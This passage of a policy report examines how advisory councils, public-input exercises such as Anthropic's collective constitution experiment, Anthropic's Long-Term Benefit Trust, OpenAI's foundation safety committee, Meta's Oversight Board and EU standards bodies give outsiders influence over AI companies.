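OpenAI heard the council's unanimous advice against adult mode in January and kept working on the feature, so crediting the council with stopping it would be too generous. The advice may still have helped by giving doubtful employees and investors an expert argument, which the *Wall Street Journal* made public before the *Financial Times* reported OpenAI's final retreat. The public learned of the advice from a newspaper because OpenAI had not committed to publishing it.

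OpenAI has not ruled out the feature for good. It told the *Financial Times* that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, and it still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The council could have some influence on that research, but OpenAI could also disband the council first.

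#### Good advice and a faulty product

Even when a company accepts advice, the resulting product may not work. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no parental alert arrived. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay.

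The experts had helped OpenAI make the alerts sound caring, which is worthwhile, but the tone helps only parents who receive an alert. To catch faults such as missing alerts, advisers would need to see test results from the finished product or be allowed to test it themselves, in addition to discussing its design.

OpenAI has continued to set up advisory groups. In September 2026 it announced one for mathematics, after an internal model solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the group's task is to guide how the company reviews and communicates such results. Mathematicians can help a lot with that, but the task is narrower than advising on whether to train or release the model.

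### How Anthropic trained a model on public votes

A council of a dozen experts can't tell a company what most people want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, tried to find out by asking about 1,000 Americans to help write a model's principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

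The experiment built on constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model with a written list of principles, or "constitution". The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and is then trained on the improved versions. Next, it compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices serve as feedback for further training. Anthropic's staff had written the original list, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment replaced their list with one from the public, in six steps.

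1. A survey company recruited adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region.

2. The participants used Polis, an online tool that displays short statements for people to agree with, disagree with or pass over. The organisers supplied some statements to start the discussion, and participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

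3. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, nonsensical or duplicates.

4. Software sorted the participants into groups that voted alike. It found two, which agreed with each other on most statements.

5. The organisers selected statements that had support in both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for a model. A statement that AI should behave in a certain way became an instruction to choose the response that did so.

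6. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own, and compared them.

The scoring rule in step 5 matters because it determines whose agreement counts. Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies the shares. With two groups, the score is

*(a₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 2) × (a₂ + 1)/(n₂ + 2)*,

where *n* is the number of people in a group who voted on the statement and *a* is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with only a handful of votes from scoring too high or too low.

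Suppose each group has 100 voters. A statement that all 100 people in one group and 45 in the other agree with has 145 supporters and scores about 0.45. A statement that 70 people in each group support has only 140 supporters but scores higher, at about 0.48. The rule favours agreement across groups over total support, which stops a large group from outvoting a small one.

This protects only the groups the software finds. Disabled people, for example, may be spread across both groups, in which case their votes carry no extra weight, even on a statement about disability. The rule also tends to leave out the most divisive questions. The participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so neither answer went into the constitution. That is a sensible way to write a list most people can accept, but the model still has to respond when a user raises the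 subject.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to them rated them about equally helpful and harmless. They also reflected similar political views. The models differed most clearly on a test of social stereotypes, where the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance.

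These results are encouraging, since public input didn't make the model worse on anything the researchers measured. They don't prove that the public has better values than Anthropic's staff. The two lists also differed in length and wording, and the organisers made many judgement calls in turning votes into training instructions, so another team could have produced a different constitution from the same votes.

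When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this experiment. It did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution for Claude, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

### Public input at OpenAI and Meta

In 2023, OpenAI argued that letting people influence the rules of systems like ChatGPT was one way to avoid "undue concentration of power" (quoted in Groves, 2023, *Going public*). It gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of choosing those rules. In January 2024, it announced that it was forming a team called Collective Alignment to continue the work.

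In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people in different countries. Participants ranked several possible answers to requests on sensitive subjects, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI found that participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where their rankings differed from it, the company considered changing the document, and it adopted some changes. It rejected a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of mass persuasion. Some participants favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI left for later.

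Five months later, the expert council unanimously objected to erotica. The two groups were answering different questions, because survey participants can say what they want a chatbot to do for adults, while psychologists know more about how it might affect people who become attached to it. But a company that receives conflicting advice can follow whichever suits its plans. This would be harder if it had to publish both sets of advice and explain its choice.

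Meta has used a slower method in its community forums, deliberative polling, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs for the company. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and put questions to experts. They then answer the questionnaire again so researchers can see how their opinions have changed. More than 6,000 people in 32 countries took part in a forum on bullying in virtual reality in 2022. A forum on generative AI followed in October 2023, and most participants accepted that a chatbot could use their past conversations to improve its answers if it told them.

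| Exercise | Participants | Who set the questions? | Who decided what to adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | The organisers began the list and participants added to it | The organisers for the research model, Anthropic for its products |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Meta and Stanford | Meta |

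People answering a quick survey may give an opinion on something they have never thought about. Deliberation gives them time to think, but whoever writes the briefing material can influence the result. Bringing in a university helps, though the company still picks the subject. Meta could ask how a chatbot should use old conversations without asking whether it should keep them. None of the participants in these forums could overrule the company, as Meta's Oversight Board can on individual posts.

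Stanford has since organised a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. A joint forum makes it harder for one company to choose questions that suit it, but each company may also be more inclined to leave the response to the others.

### What researchers found inside companies

The well-known councils and experiments are unusual, and two studies better show ordinary practice. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official guidance on participation with what AI developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, the United Nations and advocacy groups, excluding any written by private companies. The guidance recommended participation for five reasons: to rebalance decision-making power, understand the setting in which a system will operate, anticipate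 risks, build understanding and trust, and let the public scrutinise the results.

The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Most survey questions were about one system the person had worked on, which made it harder to answer from ideals rather than experience. Consulting stakeholders was an established practice, but companies did it mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. Kallina and colleagues concluded that this consultation contributed little to the goals in the guidance.

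The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific could not select AI practitioners directly, so the researchers relied on related job skills and screening questions. The study is therefore better evidence of why companies consult people than of how many do.

Groves's study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, looked more closely at commercial AI labs. She interviewed nine practitioners who had planned public participation projects or worked with their findings, and three outside experts. The practitioners believed that participation could make technology more beneficial, but their companies used it inconsistently and had no common standard for doing it well. They also said it was hard to do because it took time and money, managers had other priorities, practitioners worked apart from the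 product teams, and commercial secrecy limited what they could discuss.

Groves's twelve interviews are too few to represent the industry, but Kallina and colleagues point out that Groves chose people who already favoured participation, so practice elsewhere may well be worse. That these practitioners are isolated is also a problem for outside advisers, who need someone inside the company to take their advice to the engineers. Some companies have cut the staff most likely to do this. Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team the following March.

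Groves also found that participation was harder for general-purpose models. The developer of a hospital scheduling tool can talk to the nurses and patients who will depend on it, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users has no obvious group to consult. That may be why companies turn to national samples and to experts on broad subjects like mental health.

### When advice changes a product

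Companies have good reasons to ask for advice without giving away any power. Advice costs less than changing how a company makes decisions, even if the practitioners in Groves's study found it expensive for their budgets. It can also be quick. OpenAI consulted individual psychologists about parental controls before it had a council. A company can also choose advisers who know the subject well. Axon's board, for example, understood police misconduct in a way that engineers designing a drone might not.

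Advisers may also be more candid than people who share legal responsibility for a decision. A company director would be unlikely to put the phrase "sexy suicide coach" in the minutes. When meetings are confidential, companies will also show advisers products that they are not ready to announce. Members of Axon's board valued this early view and used what they learned to inform legislators and the public. Axon would probably have shown them less if every meeting had been public.

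The known cases may make advice look less effective than it is. Resignations make the news, but when an adviser talks a company out of a bad plan, the company usually doesn't announce it. Companies do have an incentive to publicise advice they followed, as OpenAI did with parental controls, but they are less likely to do so when it would mean revealing a bad plan.

Among the cases on record, companies most readily took advice about how to build something they had already decided to build. OpenAI changed the wording of its alerts, and Anthropic added a principle to a list. These changes cost little and did not threaten a product. They can still matter a great deal to the people affected, such as a parent reading an alert about a suicidal child.

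Advice against a product succeeded when the company had other reasons to hold back. Smith accepted the board's objections to facial recognition in 2019, when he also thought it had technical limitations. OpenAI shelved adult mode when its filters and age checks were unreliable and its investors were uneasy. Smith was enthusiastic about Taser drones, and an 8–4 board vote against them did not stop the project. After most of the board publicly resigned, the company paused the project but did not cancel it.

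Timing also mattered. Axon had not put facial recognition on its cameras when it received the board's advice, so following it would not disappoint customers or reduce sales. Altman had publicly promised adult mode before the council's January briefing, so dropping the feature then meant admitting a mistake as well as cancelling a plan. A company that wants useful advice should ask for it before announcing a plan, and one that asks afterwards may mainly want reassurance.

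Publicity can partly make up for advisers' lack of power, but only if they are free to speak. The members of Axon's board could explain their vote because they had been preparing a public report on it. Companies could give other councils the same freedom by agreeing in advance to publish their advice, redacting details that would help someone cause harm. Members might be less candid as a result, but the public would be able to see when a company has gone against unanimous advice before the product reaches them.

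## Can outsiders hold power inside an AI company's governance?

A few technology companies let people outside management overrule its decisions. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, a committee of OpenAI's parent charity can halt a model's release, and Meta has to obey an outside board's rulings on individual posts. Companies can evidently give away some power and still attract investors. But no advocacy group, union or affected community has the right to choose a member of any of these bodies.

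### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which they would elect one of five directors at first and three later. They can now fill four of the seven seats, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

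In October 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had four trustees and an empty fifth seat (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four made a career in it. The commentator Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

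Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they believed Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise the board to stop it. If the board refused, they could replace the directors they elect, and the new majority could dismiss the chief executive or order the executives to hold the model back. That is a lot of power, but using it would be slow and drastic, and the model might be on sale before they finished. They have a quicker route only where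 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires them to approve a risk report, and the board could remove that requirement without their consent.

They also have a right to advance notice of some actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked this out from the company's certificate of incorporation. The agreement governing the trust was still unpublished when loops wrote in early October.

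The trustees can also weaken their own position by leaving seats empty. Jay Kreps, a director they had elected, resigned in May 2026, and no replacement had been found by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. For about five months, the trust's three directors together could not have outvoted the others.

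#### The founders' share

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its first public offering, of 980 million shares at $83 each. The buyers paid about $81 billion but got very little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the offering, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, and issuing more stock cannot dilute its voting power. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

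Employees other than the founders will get Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So the trust's power has no expiry date, but others can amend it. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that stockholders could overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not fully disclosed. Outside investors now seem much less of a threat to the trust because they can't outvote the founders.

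Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The founders, who can overrule the trustees with the staff's help, are therefore among those with the most money at stake, while Anthropic wanted trustees who had none. Some way of overruling the trust is sensible, since trustees who choose their own successors could become negligent and nobody else could replace them. But Anthropic could have given that power to a court or a public official.

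The trust may become more important when the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers. For now, the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on that committee.

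### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that a legal power can be hard to use. On 17 November the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Staff revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, so this was not a test of a safety veto. But staff can resign and investors can withhold money whatever a board's reasons.

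In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. A legal expert quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) called it unusual for a minority owner to have such oversight.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over releases than either company has given any other body outside management. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations of major models. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to secure the state's consent, the committee can require changes to safety procedures. It can also halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

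However, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily makes the decision, so a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. In the one case where Anthropic's trustees must approve a risk report, the release does not go ahead if they do nothing. This difference could matter a great deal when the people with the power are busy or have heard only the company's side.

#### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

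California and Delaware could attach conditions to OpenAI's restructuring because their attorneys general supervise charities. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had criticised it, counts 20 concessions. The coalition thinks the most important is that, when making safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

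OpenAI's directors must leave shareholders' profits out of safety decisions altogether, which is stricter than the usual duty in a public benefit corporation to balance those profits against other interests. The directors still have plenty of room for judgement, because one who sincerely believes that a quick release will benefit humanity can vote for it, and somebody has to decide which decisions count as safety decisions.

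The non-profit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. Its directors must report to the attorneys general's offices twice a year, and senior people from the company must do so every quarter. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. OpenAI therefore cannot end the arrangement as abruptly as Google ended its advisory council.

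Critics worried most about the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a partial remedy. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including the chair of the safety committee, who did not sit on the company's board.

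The chair, Zico Kolter, already served only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the safety committee. He attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer, so his appointment seems to have met Delaware's requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee's formal powers were the same in November 2026 as a year earlier. It is harder to tell how well the committee uses them because, as Aprill pointed out, companies don't have to publish much about their governance.

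### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, has a narrower power to rule on individual content decisions. Facebook and Instagram users who have exhausted the company's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can also refer cases. The board picks a small number and publishes the reasons for its rulings. Meta must carry out each ruling unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to general policy. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but may reject them.

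The Oversight Board's best-known case shows how a ruling on one account can affect a policy. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. It also found that Facebook had no rule allowing an indefinite suspension and told the company to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set the suspension at two years and published rules for similar cases.

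The board had much less influence in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. It later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily, but could only make recommendations about them. A company can accept losing some cases if it keeps the power to change the rules used to decide them.

Meta pays for its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, to which it first gave $130 million, so it can't cut off members' pay over a ruling it dislikes. But Meta can decline to add more when the money runs out. Meta chose the first co-chairs and then selected the other early members with them. The board has since taken over the selection of new members. Members have included former judges, journalists and human rights lawyers. Some came from advocacy groups, but no group appointed them to represent it.

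An AI company could copy this arrangement for individual decisions that it can reverse, such as banning a user's account. It would work badly for releases, because an appeal comes after the decision, and once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), nobody can take back the copies.

### Independent of whom, and answerable to whom?

An independent director does not necessarily speak for the public, though people often use the word "independent" as if it meant that. Directors are independent of management if they do not work for the company, depend on its executives or stand to gain much from a particular decision. They represent a group if that group chose them, can expect an account of what they did and can replace them.

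Bernanke is independent of Anthropic's managers, but a translator who loses work to Claude had no say in choosing him and has none in whether he stays. Christiano is a stronger example of an outsider with power, because he was openly critical. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant director would not have chosen him. But if he later approved a release that most safety groups opposed, those groups could only complain.

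| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation and safety committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses new members? | The trustees | The foundation's directors | The board itself, subject to formal appointment by the trustees of its funding |
| What can they decide? | Who fills four of seven board seats | Who sits on the company's board, and whether to halt a release | Whether a post or account decision stands |
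| What do they see? | Advance notice of some actions, and certain risk reports | Briefings on safety evaluations | The case file and Meta's answers to questions |
| Who can take away the power? | The founders and employees together | OpenAI, after giving notice to officials who can sue | Meta, by not renewing the funding |
| How many members can civil society choose? | None | None | None, though outsiders can suggest candidates |

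The attorneys general come closest to representing the public in any of these arrangements. Voters in California and Delaware elect them and can vote them out. But they also have to handle the rest of their state's legal business, and their agreements with OpenAI give them notice, meetings and a route to court, not a seat. People outside the two states can't vote for them.

Anthropic's staff come closest to being an organised group of stakeholders with votes. The Class E shares show that a company can give people votes because of their relationship to it rather than their investment. Employees know things that outsiders don't and may be willing to challenge executives, but they depend on Anthropic for their salaries, so their interests may differ from those of people its products harm.

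A representative would not always make a better decision. Judging whether a test for biological weapons risk was sound requires a biologist, and a director with no constituency may find it easier to change their mind. The case for representation is stronger when the question is who should bear a risk, and for whose benefit. Specialists can tell Anthropic how often a safeguard will fail, but they have no special claim to decide how many failures other people should accept.

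### Four ways to let outsiders in

#### Directors elected by stakeholders

Delaware law lets a company give any class of stock the right to elect a director, which is how the trust's Class T share works. An AI company could issue a similar share that pays no dividends to an association of consumer groups, disability organisations and trade unions. The association would then elect one or two directors. German law already gives workers seats on the supervisory boards of large companies.

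A director elected in this way could read the board papers, question executives before they commit themselves and make the board record a dissent. That is far more than Axon's ethics board could do. But on a board of seven, the other six directors could outvote a single outsider, and whether two or three outsiders could block a decision would depend on how many votes it needed.

#### Outside votes on a safety committee

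Delaware law allows a board to delegate its powers only to committees made up of directors, so a company could not add a patient advocate to its board's safety committee and give them a vote. The advocate would have to become a director first, or join a separate body that got its power from the company's charter or a contract.

OpenAI could let outside organisations each nominate a member of its foundation's board, who would then sit on the Safety and Security Committee with a full vote. Anthropic could let outside organisations fill the fifth seat on its trust. Neither company would need to create a new body. A seat on OpenAI's committee would be closer to actual decisions, because the committee can halt a release, while Anthropic's trustees mostly choose directors.

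#### A veto over named decisions

A company could keep its board unchanged and promise not to take certain steps without an outside body's consent. These might include the first release of a model above a stated danger threshold, the removal of a safeguard, and any increase in the threshold. Delaware amended its corporation law in 2024 to let companies make such promises to current or prospective shareholders. A civil society group could buy one share to become a party to the agreement.

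The veto would need careful wording. If it covered only "new models", the company could call its next model an update or use a model internally without releasing it. Christiano's statement gives a reason to worry about internal use, since he thinks companies may soon automate AI research and that this could accelerate capabilities very rapidly. A veto over public releases might come too late to affect that risk.

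A veto can't make a company do anything new. Outsiders with a veto could have delayed ChatGPT for Teens until the parental alerts worked, if they had seen the test results. After the launch, they would have needed a different power, such as the right to demand a fix by a set date.

#### Contracts and union agreements

A contract is more modest than a seat on the board, but the company can't change it alone. A city or hospital group buying an AI system could insist that an outside panel of residents or patients see the test results and approve major changes. Big customers could bargain for such terms more easily than a small charity. The rights would last only as long as the contract and would usually cover only that customer's use of the system, so the developer could still sell the same model to others without such terms.

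Unions have won some rules on AI. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios bars them from requiring writers to use AI and obliges them to tell writers when material they provide is AI-generated. The union can enforce these rules through arbitration, but they apply to employers that use AI, not to the companies that train the models.

A union at an AI developer would find it harder to negotiate over releases. American employers must bargain about pay, hours and working conditions, but can generally refuse to discuss which products to sell. The union might do better to seek protection for employees who report a danger or decline to work on a release. Such protection would not give the union a vote, but it would help outsiders learn about internal disagreements like the one British Columbia alleges took place at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

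### Duties, secrets and investors

Directors owe their duties to the corporation, so a director chosen by disability organisations could not take orders from them or harm the company simply because they wished it. The same applies to directors chosen by investors. Before the public offering, Anthropic's preferred shareholders had their own board seat, held by Yasmin Razavi. Investors evidently valued the seat, because a director can obey the law and still bring an investor's knowledge and priorities to board discussions.

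Public benefit corporations give directors more freedom than ordinary corporations do. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer without breaching their duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the site. In a public benefit corporation, they could have considered other people's interests too. A stakeholder director could also consider those interests when deciding on a release, but could not ignore the company's finances altogether. OpenAI's mission-only rule goes further on safety decisions.

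A body with a contractual veto would mostly avoid this problem. Its members would not be directors, so they could openly argue for the people who chose them. The company's directors would have to be satisfied that signing the contract was in the company's interests, and they could more easily justify a veto over a short list of decisions than a general one.

Confidentiality is a harder problem for representatives than for independent experts. A director sees trade secrets and legal advice, and normally can't pass them on. The groups that elected the director may therefore not know how their representative voted, which makes it hard to decide whether to re-elect them. The company could agree in advance to publish votes, dissents and basic figures on incidents, and keep the technical details secret. A panel's contract could give it the right to publish its conclusions. Anthropic's external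 reviewers already work on similar terms, so secrecy is mainly a reason to limit what outsiders can disclose.

Access to security-sensitive information needs tighter limits, because spies and criminals may target anyone who knows how to steal a model or exploit a newly discovered software flaw. A committee deciding on a release needs to know what testers tried, how often the safeguards failed and what doubters within the company thought, but it doesn't need the model's weights or instructions for making a pathogen. Members could read the most sensitive reports on the company's premises, without taking copies.

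Outsiders would also need background checks. If a company can reject any nominee on security grounds without giving a reason, it has taken back the power to appoint outsiders. To prevent this, a public agency could do the checks and hear appeals. Even then, vetting would favour people like Fontaine and Stubbs, who have worked on national security for years, over a tenant organiser who has never needed a clearance. Paying for training and legal advice would help make up for the organiser's inexperience, but wouldn't reduce a government's suspicion of activists.

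Investors object that people with no money at risk could use a seat or a veto to block profitable products. According to ABC News, shareholders generally dislike even the public benefit form because it gives more power to the board. If investors paid less for an AI company's shares as a result, the company would have less to spend on computing power, including for safety research.

Investors have nonetheless bought shares in Anthropic knowing that a trust would choose most of the directors and that the founders would have the majority in general votes. Other technology companies also limit shareholders' votes. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points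 over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that giving shareholders less power raises their returns, because founders of the most promising companies may be in the best position to demand control.

Trusting a coalition of campaigners is also very different from trusting founders, who usually want their company to grow, because some campaigners would prefer that it didn't. Investors could estimate what they might lose from a veto if it were limited to a few named decisions, with published criteria and a deadline for using it. That estimate would be harder to make for a seat whose holders could object to anything.

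Investor pressure is a poor reason for Anthropic to keep civil society out. The founders arranged the company so that shareholders could not easily push them to put profit first. They could use some of that freedom to support an outside seat on the trust, even if shareholders complained.

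## How much say does civil society have in official standards and codes?

Civil society has a more secure role in official European standard-setting than in any AI company. EU law requires the standards bodies to let certain groups take part, and the EU pays for some of their work. These groups can argue over a draft line by line, but only national standards bodies can vote on it. The EU used a different process to write its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and almost a thousand people and organisations asked to take part. None of them had a vote, and the companies that would be asked to sign the code had their own meetings with the drafters.

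### How a European AI standard is made

The AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, but describes many of those duties vaguely. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) pointed out that the proposed Act required biometric identification to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying the level.

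Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and committees of 34 countries. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

The first of its standards to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. It covers the procedures and records that a provider of high-risk AI needs to develop and maintain its systems consistently. The Commission requested it in May 2023, along with standards on risk management, human oversight and other subjects, and revised the request in 2025.

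A working group of experts wrote the draft. Working groups decide by consensus, and the convenor judges whether they have reached it. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. A determined minority can therefore hold up a text if the convenor considers that minority important enough.

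The draft of EN 18286 then went to public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and cast a first vote. The final text went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. Some AI standards can now skip the formal vote under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

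The Commission still had to check the text against the AI Act. It then published a reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and the standard became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company that follows the standard now has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they prove otherwise.

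| Stage | Who decides? | What can a civil society expert do? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | Advise, if they belong to one of four recognised organisations |
| Working group draft | The group's experts, by consensus | Propose text and object, on the same terms as company experts |
| Committee decisions | National delegations | Observe, or help to form one country's position |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, by vote | Comment |
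| Formal vote | National bodies, by vote | Comment, though technical changes wait for the next revision |
| Commission review | The Commission | Lobby, with no formal role |
| After publication in the Official Journal | The Commission, if a member state or the European Parliament objects | Ask a government or the Parliament to object |

### Four organisations with a right to take part

The EU's 2012 regulation on standards requires CEN and CENELEC to facilitate participation by consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms. Annex III sets the criteria for representing these groups, and each group has one organisation. ANEC represents consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, and the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) represents environmental interests. Small Business Standards (SBS) represents businesses, so only the other three belong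 to civil society.

These Annex III organisations can join any technical committee or working group, read its working documents and comment at both ballots, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation to committee officers. Their experts have the same rights as everyone else in a working group, but they are observers in the committee above it, which takes the main decisions.

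Unlike other participants, Annex III organisations also have the right to attach a formal opinion to a ballot, favourable or unfavourable, which national members can read before they vote. The committee must consider an unfavourable opinion, usually at its next meeting, but decides for itself how to respond. CEN's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* states that the opinion "does not affect the outcome of the vote". An organisation that still objects can appeal against the standard's ratification, according to a leaflet from ANEC.

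In the January 2026 presentation, ETUC called the right of opinion "nice to have" but said that it had "limited teeth" and that ETUC seldom used it. A union that wants to stop a draft needs national members to vote against it.

Any group can try to win over its national standards body from the inside. Each national body has a "mirror committee", which discusses the European drafts and decides how the country will vote. A consumer group can join, often for a fee, and ask for a place in its country's delegation. Under CEN's voting guidance, a national body should abstain if the interested parties in its country can't agree, so a minority that holds out could in theory turn a yes into an abstention. It would need to start early, though, because CEN expects a country that approved a draft at the enquiry stage to approve the final text as well, unless the draft has changed substantially or an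 official assessor has rejected it.

Taking part in even one national standards body is hard for a small organisation, and ETUC says it doesn't have 34 experts to send to 34 of them. It has between 14 and 17 experts for all its work on standards, which also covers face masks, wind turbines and hairdressers' gloves. Observers also can't always attend meetings. In 2024 the Annex III organisations objected to a plan to let the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC make decisions in members-only sessions. ETUC (2024) called the plan a step back from inclusiveness.

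ETUC also thinks some subjects don't belong in standards at all. Its examples include international standards on allocating staff and managing their performance, which employers and unions would otherwise negotiate. A union that joins the committee drafting such a standard may improve the text but also help move the subject out of collective bargaining, where unions have real power.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

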